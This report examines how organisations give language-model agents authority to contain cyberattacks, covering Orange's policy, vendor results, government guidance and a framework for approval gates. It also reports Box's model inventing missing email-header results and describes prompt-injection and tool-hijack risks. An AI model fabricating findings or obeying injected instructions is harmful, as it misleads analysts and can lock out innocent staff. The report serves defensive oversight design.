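For the stolen password, if an analyst started promptly, Critical Start could investigate for 10 minutes and still suspend the account well within 29 minutes, which CrowdStrike gives as the average time an attacker takes to move to another machine. If the case waited half an hour in a queue, Blackpoint's agent would have a clear advantage.

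Analysts who keep control of containment may still not see every threat. Critical Start says in *We Built the Foundation First. That’s the Whole Story* that its registry of known harmless behaviour has filtered out about 99.8 per cent of incoming events. The company builds the registry from past investigations and updates it with each closed case, so if an analyst wrongly closes a case as harmless, the registry might filter out similar attacks later, before analysts can contain them.

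## What organisations running these agents have reported

Organisations that run language-model agents in their own security operations have written a lot about triage and investigation but very little about containment. The most useful account is by Willem Berroubache, a security architect at the French telecoms company Orange, because he has published the rules for when an agent may contain an attack without asking anyone.

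### Orange's five agents

Orange's system watches part of a 5G core, the central systems of a mobile network, which check subscribers' identities and route their traffic. In InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, published in July 2026, Berroubache divides the work among five agents:

- The triage agent classifies security events and decides whether a pattern is new.
- The detection engineering agent writes rules for detecting new patterns.
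- The response agent proposes containment actions and estimates how much damage each could do.
- The context agent fetches information about equipment and network layout for the others.
- The reviewer checks every proposal before anything happens.

A conventional machine-learning model first scores how unusual each event is, and only the most unusual events reach the language-model agents. This keeps the system fast, at a few seconds per event, but an attack that closely resembles ordinary traffic may never reach the agents.

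Suppose strange control messages appear on a part of the core that carries customers' data. The triage agent looks up which customers depend on that equipment, finds that the pattern is new, and sends requests to two other agents at once. The detection engineering agent writes a rule that would have caught the pattern earlier, and the response agent proposes a way to contain it. Both proposals go to the reviewer.

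The response agent can't operate the containment tools while it prepares a proposal, but if the reviewer approves the proposal, the system carries out the containment without human approval. The agent therefore has containment authority, within limits set by Orange's engineers.

The reviewer also uses a language model, but Berroubache does not let the model make the safety decision. The reviewer sends the details to Open Policy Agent, an open-source tool that applies rules written as code, and acts on the answer. The same details always produce the same answer, and engineers can test each rule before using it. Berroubache strongly advises against writing safety rules into a prompt and letting the model reason about them.

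A second tool, Kyverno, checks approved changes to the underlying software platform. For example, it can block a program from an untrusted source or a network rule that allows traffic from anywhere. It does not check whether a piece of equipment should be cut off.

### What the policy does with a containment proposal

The policy sets stricter limits on containment than on the other two kinds of action. The agent may contain an attack only if its confidence is at least 0.9 and the blast radius is at most 0.2. Berroubache defines blast radius here as the share of customer traffic an action could affect. A new detection rule needs a confidence of at least 0.7 and a blast radius of at most 0.5.

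For a containment proposal, the published code works through these steps in order:

1. If the equipment is on a list of sensitive elements, send the proposal to an analyst.
2. If the blast radius is above 0.2, reject the proposal.
3. If the confidence is at least 0.9 and the action is reversible, carry it out.
4. In any other case, send the proposal to an analyst.

The results for some sample proposals are as follows:

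| Blast radius | Confidence | Reversible? | On the sensitive list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | Yes | No | Runs |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | Yes | No | Escalates to an analyst |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | No | No | Escalates to an analyst |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | Yes | No | Rejected |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | Yes | Yes | Escalates to an analyst |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | Yes | Yes | Escalates to an analyst |

Step 4 is a good default because it sends a proposal to a person if, for example, the response agent omits the confidence score. The check against the sensitive list is less safe. If the agent misspells the name of a protected element, it won't match the list and the containment could run. Orange may check names elsewhere, but anyone copying the code should make sure that unknown names also go to an analyst.

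The units are unclear as well. The field's name ends in "pct", which suggests that 0.2 means 0.2 per cent, but a "share" of 0.2 would normally mean 20 per cent. On a network with 20 million equally active customers, an agent could cut off 40,000 without approval under the first reading and 4 million under the second.

Customer traffic is also an incomplete measure of harm. Suspending the account of the engineer who repairs the network would affect no traffic at first, so the suspension could score close to zero. To protect such an account, Orange would have to put it on the sensitive list, but both entries in the published list are network equipment.

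### Where the numbers come from

The response agent estimates both the blast radius and its own confidence. If it misreads the network layout and puts the blast radius at 0.1 when the true figure is 0.6, the policy will approve the action. The policy applies its limits reliably, but it cannot detect that the estimate is wrong.

Berroubache recognises this problem for configuration changes, which the reviewer has to validate separately so that no agent confirms the safety of a change it proposed. The same reasoning applies to containment. Orange's equipment inventory records which customers each element serves, so the reviewer could perhaps calculate the blast radius itself instead of using the agent's estimate.

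The confidence score is harder to check, partly because it's unclear what it measures. In Berroubache's example, the triage agent requests a containment action "assuming this signaling pattern is malicious". A score of 0.94 might then mean that the action would probably stop an attack if there is one, while the strange messages could still come from a faulty software update. Elsewhere in the InfoQ article, Berroubache writes that the response agent handles confirmed threats, but the policy has no field to record whether anyone has confirmed the threat. An organisation adapting the design should add that field.

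Berroubache would now split the reviewer into two parts, one to check each action beforehand and one to check afterwards whether it had the expected effect, so that engineers could adjust the policy. The later check would be particularly useful for confidence scores. If only 70 per cent of the actions the agent scored above 0.9 turned out to be right, Orange would know to raise the threshold or stop relying on the score.

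### Rejected proposals

Berroubache writes that proposals that would affect too much traffic go to an analyst, but in his code the policy rejects them.

The difference matters most in a serious attack. An attacker who has spread through much of the network may be impossible to contain without disrupting many customers. A person should decide whether to do that, but under the published code the reviewer would reject the proposal without alerting an analyst. Orange may alert its staff another way. An organisation copying the policy could change "reject" to "escalate" in that step.

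Berroubache's earlier account for the CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, matches the text rather than the code. He also writes that after an escalation, an analyst receives a message in Mattermost, a chat tool, with commands to approve, dismiss or investigate, along with the agents' full reasoning. He does not mention a deadline for answering.

In the same account, the agent always escalates decisions about assets such as control systems, identity stores, and anything customer-facing or subject to compliance rules. Much of a mobile network's core fits that description, so the agent may be able to contain attacks on only a small part of it without approval.

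### What Orange has measured

Berroubache reports that the average times to detect and respond to incidents each fell by about 40 per cent. The agents also generated more than 80 detection rules, and the human work for each new rule fell from about three hours to 15 minutes.

These are internal measurements comparing the system with Orange's previous one on the same kinds of incident. Berroubache does not give the starting times, so a 40 per cent cut could mean going from 50 minutes to 30 or from ten minutes to six. He also does not separate incidents that the agents contained alone from those where an analyst approved the action or carried it out. Some of the improvement may come from analysts starting with a better investigation.

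Neither account gives the number of containment actions the system has executed. Orange should be able to provide this number, because according to the CNCF account its monitoring tracks how often the reviewer executes, rejects and escalates proposals. Berroubache mentions "hundreds of such flows per day", referring to the sequence in which the agents propose both a rule and a containment. But if hundreds of cases a day have produced only about 80 rules in total, most cases must end without a new rule, and many may also end without containment.

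It is also unclear how much of the system was live when Orange took these measurements. In June 2026, Berroubache described it as "in active development with a rollout underway", and faster response was still a goal. A month later he called it a production pattern with measured outcomes. Both could be true if Orange had deployed it in some places and was still extending it. The two accounts also describe different agents. The June version has a coordinator directing agents that detect, analyse, remediate and notify. Orange may have redesigned the system between the two accounts, or Berroubache may have described it at a different level of detail.

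The two accounts are good evidence that a named operator has built an agent with authority to contain attacks and has started to deploy it, but much weaker evidence of how often the agent has used that authority or been wrong.

Berroubache says he underestimated the work of writing the policy, especially the blast-radius limits, which took several rounds with the security team. He also sent too many events to the language models at first, and thinks filtering them from the start would have saved three months of firefighting. In the abstract for a September talk, Berroubache (2026) lists other failures from running agents in a large, regulated environment. Agents lost track of their task partway through, and trust boundaries broke down when one agent delegated work to another.

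He considers the design unsafe for any organisation without engineers who can take responsibility for the policy. Ensarguet, also of Orange, told TM Forum that agentic AI is "a direct entry point" into the core of the company's network, so Orange has reason to be careful.

### DXC's savings and its response actions

DXC, an IT services company with more than 130,000 employees, uses agents from the security company 7AI in its own SOC and sells them to customers as a managed service. The reported results mostly concern work saved in triage. 7AI's *One of the world's largest, most successful agentic security deployments* reports an 80 per cent reduction in the time spent by Tier 1 analysts, who do the first sorting of alerts, and 95 to 99 per cent fewer tickets for people to review. DXC's *We went first* (2026) adds that the company has automated 99 per cent of alerts. The agents could achieve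 these results by investigating alerts and closing false alarms, without containing an attack.

One figure in DXC's account, "Greater than 95% remediation accuracy", does seem to concern response, but DXC does not define it. It could be the proportion of the agents' actions that fixed the problem, or of their recommendations that analysts accepted. A year earlier the company gave almost the same number without the word "remediation", and two of its other figures have also changed labels.

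| Figure | In 2025 | In September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | Accuracy | Remediation accuracy |
| About 67 per cent | Cut in investigation time, or in time to respond | Cut in investigation time |
| About 225,000 hours | Saved by security teams using 7AI's platform | Saved across DXC's security operations |

*Cybersecurity at machine speed* (Anthony, 2025) gives the accuracy figure and describes the 67 per cent as a cut in investigation time, whereas SecurityBrief reports it as a cut in mean time to respond. DXC (2025) gives the hours figure and attributes it to security teams using 7AI's platform that year, apparently including customers other than DXC.

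The total also grew by only about 1,000 hours between the two years. It should have grown far more if DXC's agents were still saving time at close to the earlier rate, so the September figures probably repeat old results rather than measure another year of use.

Anthony says DXC's agents may add information to alerts and close harmless ones automatically, but "sensitive containment" needs a human check. They may also take actions approved in advance. This could allow an agent to carry out less sensitive containment by itself, such as isolating a trainee's laptop, but Anthony lists no such actions and DXC has not published a count of them.

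DXC also reports that its customers' agents have processed more than 100,000 incidents and that the average time to resolve an incident has fallen by 83 per cent. As with Palo Alto Networks' figures for resolution time, much of the reduction could come from closing false alarms faster.

### Agents that leave the decision to people

In a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security products, 14 per cent of security professionals said they let AI act without human approval. In answer to another question, 74 per cent said they were limiting AI's autonomy until it could explain its decisions better. Some of the 14 per cent may have been thinking of older kinds of automation, so the proportion letting language-model agents contain attacks could be smaller.

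An anonymous security chief at a Fortune 500 company describes the more cautious approach in *CISO at F500 Company on automating security operations with AI agents*, an undated interview with Asplund. The company built its own agents using OpenAI's models. They compare new alerts with old ones to find duplicates and false alarms, but people make the final decision on every recommended action, even closing an alert. Asked what an agent might do alone within a year, the security chief suggested closing duplicates and false alarms. People would therefore still approve containment.

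The security chief worries about incorrect decisions but not much about downtime, because the agents work within a restricted security team. That makes sense while the agents can only recommend actions, but if one could isolate machines, an incorrect decision could cause downtime.

Elastic, which sells security software, has also kept analysts in charge in its own SOC. Its agents investigate each alert, give a verdict and recommend a response, and an analyst closes the case. Elastic reported in an earlier post that using the agents cut a 30-minute investigation to under three minutes.

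Elastic's agents were fast, but at first their verdicts were right only about 60 per cent of the time, and analysts stopped reading their summaries. Elastic raised accuracy to 92 per cent without changing the model. It gave the agents the instructions its engineers had written for each detection rule, details of the employee involved, and the reasons analysts had given for closing similar cases in the past 30 days. In the stolen-password case, this information would show whether the employee was about to leave the company and whether the same rule usually raised false alarms.

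However, Elastic calculates accuracy by comparing the agent's verdict with the analyst's reason for closing the case, and it gives analysts a "Close Case: AI Correct" button. Analysts who click it without checking would make the agent look more accurate than it is. Elastic could test for this by having analysts investigate a sample of cases without seeing the verdict first. Until then, the 92 per cent figure is encouraging for an agent that assists analysts, but it is a poor basis for letting the agent suspend accounts based on its verdicts.

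Google uses agents in its own detection and response team mainly to summarise complicated cases and analyse suspicious code. *How Google Does It* (Chuvakin and Swierad, 2025) explains that each agent has an identity and a defined list of actions it may take. Google was also evaluating "quality" agents that check other agents' work. A second agent could notice that the evidence does not support a verdict, which Orange's policy cannot do because it only compares numbers with limits. But the second agent could make the same mistake as the first, particularly if both use the same model. An organisation that can afford both safeguards should use a second agent to look for errors and keep fixed limits on what either agent can do.

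### Investigations by the thousand

Microsoft has published two versions of the same result from its own SOC. It says in a blog post, *The agentic SOC*, that agents supervised by its security staff automate 75 per cent of phishing and malware investigations. It says in a white paper, *The Agentic SOC*, that custom agents autonomously investigate 75 per cent of incoming incidents. The white paper's claim is much broader, because many incidents involve neither phishing nor malware, so the blog post's claim is safer to quote.

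The 75 per cent figure covers only investigations, though the white paper describes the change as a move "from manual analysis to automated containment". The paper lists isolating an account among the medium-risk actions that a person should approve. The blog post places agents that contain compromised accounts in the last of three stages, after an organisation has learned to trust them.

Microsoft says in the blog post that automatic attack disruption, an older system, contains tens of thousands of attacks a month and stops ransomware in three minutes on average. It gives the system a "99.99% confidence rating" and describes the controls as deterministic. None of these figures applies to the supervised agents, although Microsoft discusses both as parts of one "agentic SOC".

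Anthropic (2026) describes CLUE, a tool its security team built that uses the company's Claude models to sort alerts and answer analysts' questions. For an unusual sign-in, Claude can check the company's chat messages to see whether the employee had mentioned travelling. The share of alerts that were false alarms fell from about a third to 7 per cent, and investigations that used to take hours took three or four minutes.

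Anthropic reports that CLUE made roughly 27,000 tool calls in 30 days, an average of 25 per investigation, which implies about 1,080 investigations. It estimates that the work would have taken people 1,870 hours, or about an hour and three-quarters per investigation. The company says it is still learning how to measure accuracy, and it does not report that CLUE suspended any accounts or isolated any machines.

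Anthropic's team lets Claude choose how to investigate, so it may handle the same alert differently on different days. The team sees this as an advantage because a second investigation sometimes finds something the first missed. If the verdict triggered a suspension, this variation would be much less welcome, because an employee's access could depend on how Claude happened to investigate. An organisation could keep the benefit by running several investigations of the same alert and sending it to an analyst whenever they disagree.

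Vendors' customers have mostly described agents that assist analysts. BizTech's *Google Cloud Next 2026* (2026) reports that Shopify has gone "all in" on agents in its security operations centre, where analysts use them to investigate and triage alerts faster. Target's security chief, Jodie Kautt, says the retailer's partnership with Google has reduced triage time. Neither account describes an agent containing an attack.

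Tyson Foods' security chief, Matt Bunch, told Palo Alto Networks (2026) that the company's median time to respond had halved. He attributed the drop to the move to a single security platform, though, and said the agents reduced the time staff spent on manual triage.

### Box and OpenAI come closer to containment

Box, which sells online file storage, is one of the few other companies to say that its own agent takes containment steps. *Big Security Bet #1*, an undated Box post about the company's plans for 2026, reports that the agent automatically runs predefined response procedures for about 38 per cent of incoming events, mostly routine, lower-risk cases. The agent executes "containment or investigative steps", then recommends closing the case or passes it to a person.

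Box adds that this happens "Always with a human in the loop", and that the person reviews the agent's conclusions. Box does not say in the post whether this review comes before or after containment, so it is unclear whether the agent has authority to contain attacks. The 38 per cent includes cases where the agent only investigated.

The company's agent examined email headers, which include the results of checks on whether a message really came from its claimed sender. The company reported that when some of these results were missing, the model sometimes invented them. Its answer was still in the correct format, so an automatic format check did not catch the error. Requiring the model to fill in fields such as "findings" made the problem worse, because it sometimes wrote something even when it had found nothing.

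The model could also be very confident on weak evidence, which Box recognised as dangerous in a workflow that acts on the model's verdicts. Orange's policy relies on the agent's own confidence score, and Box's finding is direct evidence against doing so. A containment proposal with an invented header result and a confidence of 0.95 would pass Orange's confidence test.

Box responded by making its model's instructions much stricter. The model must now follow a fixed order, point to observable evidence before reaching a conclusion, and stop at the first suspicious condition. It may not guess at anything missing from the headers. Anthropic's team instead gave its model more freedom, but for a different task. Choosing its own queries helps a model explore an unfamiliar attack, but is unnecessary for deciding whether an email passed a standard check. Box has not published error rates from before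 and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how well it worked.

Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in *The Defender's Window* in August 2026 that AI triages almost all of the company's initial security alerts before people see them. He said OpenAI was "increasingly connecting these detections to bounded automated responses", while people kept responsibility for the highest-impact decisions. A response that suspends an account based on a model's verdict would give the model containment authority, but Brockman does not name any of the responses or say how many have run.

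His advice to other organisations is more cautious. He suggests they start by letting an agent review old alerts with read-only access while a person makes every decision. Later they can use it on live alerts, and then let it close narrowly defined false alarms by itself. The Fortune 500 security chief would also start by automating the closure of such false alarms.

OpenAI has published more detailed results for a different security job, finding and fixing flaws in its own software. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that agents wrote all the fixes, people reviewed the consequential ones, and staff later rolled back 0.53 per cent. OpenAI also expanded the agents' work separately from their permission to make changes. A security team could do the same for containment by letting an agent investigate every alert but suspend only a few kinds of account, then publishing the percentage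 of suspensions that staff reversed.

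## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

An organisation that lets an agent contain attacks has to decide which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's approval. Waiting for approval gives an attacker more time, but acting on a wrong verdict can lock out an employee or stop a server the business needs. Security leaders disagree about which risk is greater.

### Speed against disruption

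George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, argues that attacks now happen too fast to wait for human approval. Alspach (2026), in *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026*, quotes him as saying that attacks happen "at inference speed", meaning as fast as a language model can work out its next step, and leave "no time at all" to respond. His colleague Adam Meyers says attackers' agents can complete an intrusion in minutes. Nicole (2026), in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, reports that CrowdStrike tracked 26 such intrusions in 30 days. That is few for a company of CrowdStrike's size, so most organisations probably still face slower attacks more often.

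Others agree that people are too slow. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) wants defensive software to act without waiting for approval at every step. The World Economic Forum's *Is this how to prepare for an agentic AI driven future?* (2026) says human-driven processes alone are insufficient for defence, but adds that agents should earn autonomy under clear policy limits.

Cautious security leaders argue that a wrong containment can itself stop the business. Mitiga's *Autonomy Is Earned, Not Installed* (2026), by a former security leader at Intuit, gives the examples of revoking a credential while a sale is closing and quarantining a production system. Colleagues lose trust in the security team after a bad action, whereas a bad recommendation takes a few minutes to review. Koh (2026), in *Why security leaders are cautious about agentic AI*, would leave final decisions with people because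 those decisions directly affect the business.

Most of the others disagree less than their headlines suggest. Kurtz told SiliconANGLE that a person could stay involved "if something's really critical", and Aubley would keep approval for isolating high-value systems. Both sell the kind of software they recommend. Steve Durbin of the Information Security Forum, a membership association, wants human approval as the default, but in SecurityWeek's *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense* he accepts that automated containment can save an organisation in the first seconds of an attack. The three differ mainly over the many systems that matter more than a trainee's laptop but less than the payroll server.

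Kurtz's main example is weaker evidence for removing approval than he implies. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. By Kurtz's own account, Hugging Face's security tools recorded the activity but did not raise enough alarms to page the administrators, so the delay came before anyone had a containment action to approve.

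Delegating containment to a language-model agent helps most when an attack leaves enough time for the agent to investigate but not enough for a person to respond. The agent needs a minute or more to investigate, so a fixed rule that blocks the activity immediately would be a better defence against an attack that leaves no time for this.

### What governments advise

Official guidance on response actions is cautious but not entirely consistent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) suggests that AI could run several response playbooks at once "at machine speed", with people overseeing high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, the AI would propose containment for a person to review. But it also recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating even one laptop changes its state, so a literal reading would prevent AI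 from containing any attack without approval. The directorate more likely means that playbooks may handle familiar, low-impact cases without approval, but an organisation that must follow the guidance should ask the directorate.

The directorate also warns of oversight fatigue. An analyst who has approved 200 correct isolations may approve the next one without reading it, so requiring approval for every action can make analysts less careful with the approvals that matter.

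The Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, give stricter advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Their advice covers agents in general, and they do not say whether suspending a trainee's account would qualify. After the Hugging Face break-in, the directorate (2026) recommended setting clear approval points for riskier actions, having a way to reverse actions where necessary, and giving agents more autonomy only as assurance improves.

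None of these documents specifies whether an agent may isolate a particular laptop at 2:15 a.m., so the organisation has to decide that itself and write down its decision.

### A written record of the decision

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, has published a form for this purpose. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes a table with one row for each security workflow in which an AI mistake would be costly or hard to reverse. Each row records five decisions:

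- **Autonomy:** how independently the agent may take each kind of action.
- **Accountable person:** who answers for what the agent does.
- **Gate:** where a person approves, overrides or reverses an action.
- **Residual risk:** what harm could still happen, and which safeguard limits it.
- **Re-evaluation trigger:** which events reopen the decision, and when it expires.

The autonomy column uses five levels, adapted from the scale for self-driving cars.

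| Level | Name | What happens when the agent suspects a stolen account |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Manual | A person investigates and suspends it without AI |
| L1 | Advisory | The agent recommends suspension and a person does it |
| L2 | Supervised | The agent suspends it after a person approves |
| L3 | Conditional | The agent suspends it alone, within set limits |
| L4 | Independent | The agent suspends it alone and a person audits the action later |

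Containment authority begins at L3. In a shorter version for SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser calls the step from Supervised to Conditional the biggest jump in authority. On some other scales, "level 3" still includes human approval, so the record should give each level's name as well as its number.

### List the actions and the assets

Zeltser advises starting with the authority that agents already have, and describing how each workflow runs today rather than how the team meant it to run. This could reveal a playbook that somebody set up months ago to run on an agent's verdicts. The team should search its automation tools for every rule that can suspend, isolate or block something, then trace what triggers each one.

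Each item on the list needs to be a single action. "Respond to a stolen password" is too broad because it could include suspending the account, ending its sessions, forcing a password reset and isolating a server, and a mistake in each would have different consequences. The team then pairs each action with the accounts or machines it could affect.

Security staff may not know which machines the business most needs. The organisation's business continuity plan, which sets out how to keep essential work going during a disruption, can help identify them. SecurityWeek reports that guidance from US and Australian agencies describes response playbooks as combining such plans with incident response plans. A machine's importance also depends on timing, since the finance team may be able to do without a server for an hour in mid-month but not on payday.

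### Rate reversibility and blast radius

Zeltser rates each action by how much damage a mistake could cause and by whether staff can undo it faster than the damage spreads. The second test is stricter than asking only whether the action can be undone. Reconnecting an isolated payroll server may take one minute, but employees will still be paid late if the isolation made the company miss the bank's deadline.

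He also sorts actions into five classes: Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. A change is a Write if the agent can fully undo it within the same system, using authority it already has. If any part of the change can't be undone this way, it is a Delete. Isolating a computer is a Write because the agent can reconnect it. Killing a program is a Delete because the contents of its memory are lost, and they may have been the only evidence of the attack. Quarantining a file is also a Delete because restoring the file depends on a saved copy.

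The classes help identify actions that can't be cleanly undone, but they don't rank actions by harm. Under Zeltser's test, suspending an account would be a Write, while ending an employee's session would be a Delete, since the agent cannot restore the session. For most employees the suspension is far more disruptive. A team that required approval for every Delete but for no Write would let the agent suspend accounts without approval but not end sessions, so it needs the blast-radius rating as well.

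Teams also need to test how they reverse an action. Mitiga advises asking how fast the team can reverse a wrong action and who gets paged, and keeping the agent to recommendations if the answer is vague. A team could isolate a spare laptop at night and time how long the help desk takes to reconnect it. If the only person with permission to reconnect machines starts work at nine, a machine wrongly isolated overnight stays offline until then.

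### Choose a gate

The choice between acting and waiting comes down to three estimates:

- *p* is the probability that the attack is real.
- *H* is the harm an attacker would do while the action waits for approval.
- *D* is the cost of taking the action when there is no attack.

If the agent waits, the organisation loses *H* whenever the attack is real, for an average cost of *p* × *H*. If the agent acts at once, the organisation loses *D* whenever the alert is false, for an average cost of (1 − *p*) × *D*. The agent should therefore act without approval when

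*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as *p* > *D* ÷ (*H* + *D*).

This assumes that the reviewer approves the action against every real attack and declines it for every false alarm. The loss from taking a compromised machine offline cancels out, because the machine goes offline either way.

The following figures are illustrative.

| Machine | *H* | *D* | Act without approval if *p* is above |
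|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $30,000 | $2,000 | About 6% |
| Production database | $30,000 | $200,000 | About 87% |

The agent could isolate the laptop on fairly weak evidence but would need strong evidence to isolate the database. A single confidence threshold for all containment, like the one in Orange's policy, cannot reflect this difference.

*H* depends heavily on how long approval takes. If an analyst on shift answers within two minutes, and the attacker can do only $1,000 of harm in that time, the threshold for the laptop rises from about 6 to 67 per cent. It can therefore be reasonable to require approval for an action during the day but not at night. An organisation with analysts on duty around the clock has less to gain from delegating containment, however fast its agent is.

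The table also holds *H* constant, although an attacker could probably do far more harm in a production database than on a laptop. If *H* for the database were $1 million, the threshold would fall to about 17 per cent. That lower threshold is a real objection to requiring approval for every important system, because those are also the systems where an attacker can do the most damage. But the rule compares average costs, and a business might not survive one very expensive mistake. Where *D* could be ruinous, or nobody can estimate it within a factor of ten, it is safer to require approval and pay somebody to be on call.

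Real reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly approved action on one in five false alarms, waiting for their approval would prevent only four-fifths of the unnecessary disruption, and the two thresholds in the table would fall to about 5 and 84 per cent. These changes are small compared with the effect of a slow reply or a bad estimate of *D*.

For the organisation with the stolen finance password, the gates might look like this:

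| Action | What a mistake would do | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| End an employee's sessions | Make one person sign in again | None |
| Suspend an ordinary account | Stop one person working | Approval by day, none at night |
| Isolate an ordinary laptop | Stop one person working | Approval by day, none at night |
| Suspend an administrator | Lock out someone who may be needed to repair the damage | Approval from a person on call |
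| Isolate the payroll server | Delay everyone's pay | Approval from a person on call |

Zeltser adds a rule that could make these gates stricter. When one command combines actions from different classes, the lowest autonomy level among them applies to the whole command. For example, if the agent may suspend accounts on its own but needs approval to reset passwords, a command that does both needs approval.

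Zeltser's other rule covers agents that read emails, web pages or other text an attacker may have written, since the attacker can hide instructions there (prompt injection). Such an agent would need approval for any damaging or hard-to-reverse action, or else tighter limits on what it can change. Almost every agent that investigates attacks reads such text, so under this rule many security teams would have to either approve each containment action or allow only a few, on a short list of machines.

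### Give the agent a limited identity

An approval requirement works only if the agent cannot bypass it. Zeltser recommends a separate identity for each workflow, with only the permissions that its row allows. The identity for sorting phishing reports might only read mail, while the one for handling stolen accounts could suspend ordinary employees' accounts but not administrators' accounts. If both workflows shared one identity, the agent could suspend accounts while sorting phishing reports. The agent must not be able to choose which identity it uses, or pass a task to another agent with more authority.

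*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives an example of the risk of broad permissions. An organisation lets a purchasing agent use its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at installation. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and approves payments through it. The logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent at work. In a SOC, an attacker in the same position might use the agent to suspend the analysts' accounts.

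The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. For containment, the identity system should check the list of protected accounts every time the agent tries to suspend an account. The software that isolates machines should also enforce the limit on how many the agent may isolate, so that a mistaken or manipulated agent cannot change it.

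Zeltser writes that few products can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run. Elastic's *Why 2026 is the Year to Upgrade to an Agentic AI SOC* describes agents that can isolate machines once their confidence meets a threshold the customer sets, but a threshold alone would not stop an agent from isolating the payroll server. If neither the product nor a manual check can enforce the grant as written, Zeltser advises lowering it to one they can enforce.

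### Run the agent in shadow

Shadow running, the test Blackpoint used before letting its agent act, supplies the estimate of *p*. An organisation can run its own as follows:

1. Connect the agent to live alerts, using an identity that can read but not act.
2. For each alert, save the agent's verdict, the action it would have taken, the exact account or machine, and the time.
3. Have analysts handle the same alerts as usual, without seeing the agent's answer.
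4. Give disagreements to a senior analyst, without revealing which answer came from the agent.
5. Count the right and wrong proposals separately for each action and type of asset.
6. After a month or so, recheck a sample of alerts that both the agent and the analysts called harmless, because evidence of a missed attack may have appeared since.

An action on the wrong target counts as wrong even if the attack was real. For example, an agent might correctly detect that an employee's password was stolen but propose suspending the account of the employee's manager, which would lock out an innocent person.

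The test must use the organisation's real mix of alerts, because even an agent with a low error rate can make many wrong containments when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 alerts are real attacks, and an agent detects 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless alerts. On average, it would contain 9.5 of the 10 attacks and wrongly act on 9.9 of the 990 harmless alerts, so slightly more than half its actions would be mistakes.

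A test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless alerts would hide this problem.

| Alerts in the test | Correct containments | Wrong containments | Share of actions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 attacks, 990 harmless | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 500 attacks, 500 harmless | 475 | 5 | 99% |

The agent is equally good at telling attacks from harmless alerts in both rows. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99 per cent figure even if half of a customer's isolations were wrong. The share of alerts that are real attacks also varies between organisations. At the 19 per cent rate in Microsoft's 2024 customer data, about 96 per cent of this agent's actions would be correct.

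With 10 attacks per 1,000 alerts, *p* for this agent's proposals is about 49 per cent. Under the illustrative costs, that is easily enough to let the agent isolate laptops at night, even though about half the isolations would be mistakes. It is much too low for production databases. To reach the 87 per cent needed for databases while still catching 95 per cent of attacks, the agent would have to cut its false alarms from 1 per cent of harmless alerts to about 0.14 per cent.

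The organisation should use this measured share for *p* rather than the agent's confidence score, unless the shadow records show the score is reliable.

A short test may not contain enough proposals to settle the question. If an agent correctly proposed 22 database isolations in a row, the organisation could be about 95 per cent confident that its true success rate was above 87 per cent. If the agent made one mistake, the organisation would need 35 proposals for the same confidence. Many organisations would wait years to see that many attacks on their databases, so they have good reason to keep approval for rare, expensive actions even if the agent has never been wrong. Staged attacks can help measure how many attacks the agent misses, but the team must leave them out when calculating *p* because they make attacks look more common than they are.

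### Grant one action at a time

An agent with a good record on laptops may still choose the wrong accounts to suspend, so each action needs its own evidence. Mitiga separates detecting attacks, gathering background information, linking related events, recommending actions and taking them, and would let an agent earn trust in each separately. The talk *Trust, Then Autonomy* (2026) also treats autonomy as something the customer grants over time, based on evidence, regardless of what the vendor calls the product.

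Zeltser's sample row for isolating computers, which uses invented values, shows what a first grant of authority might look like. The agent starts at L2, with an analyst approving each isolation. After a quarter of accurate isolations, the SOC manager may raise it to L3, but only for high-confidence detections and up to five workstations per incident. The head of incident response must still approve isolating a sixth workstation or any server. Every isolation pages the person on call, and the help desk can release a wrongly isolated machine within minutes.

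The limit of five workstations per incident keeps the damage from one bad decision small, but a faulty detection rule that opened 40 incidents could still lead the agent to isolate 200 workstations. An hourly limit across all incidents would prevent that.

The agent stays at L2, or returns there, after two false isolations in a quarter. This fixed count is simple to apply, but two mistakes in four isolations have the same effect as two in 400. Similarly, "a quarter of accurate isolations" might include only three isolations. An organisation could instead require a minimum number of cases and set the limit as a percentage, based on its own estimates of *H* and *D*. It could still require an immediate review after any wrong isolation of a server.

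### Set an expiry date

Every grant of authority in Zeltser's matrix expires. Any authority above L2 drops back to L2, where the agent has to ask before acting, unless the accountable person renews it. Renewal should be based on the agent's recent record. Zeltser suggests tracking how many renewals are overdue and how many were approved without evidence, since either can leave an agent with authority that nobody has reconsidered.

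In a SOC, a weekday morning is a better time for a grant to expire than a weekend. If a grant expires at midnight on a Saturday, the next stolen account may stay open until Monday. In Zeltser's scheme, the drop in authority also applies to reading data, so the agent could not investigate without approval. A team can avoid this by recording investigation in a separate row with its own expiry date.

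Some events should prompt an early review of an agent's authority. Zeltser includes a significant change to the agent's model or version, because the agent's record comes from the old one. Customers who buy an agent need the vendor to tell them about such changes, and could return the agent to shadow running until it has enough new results.

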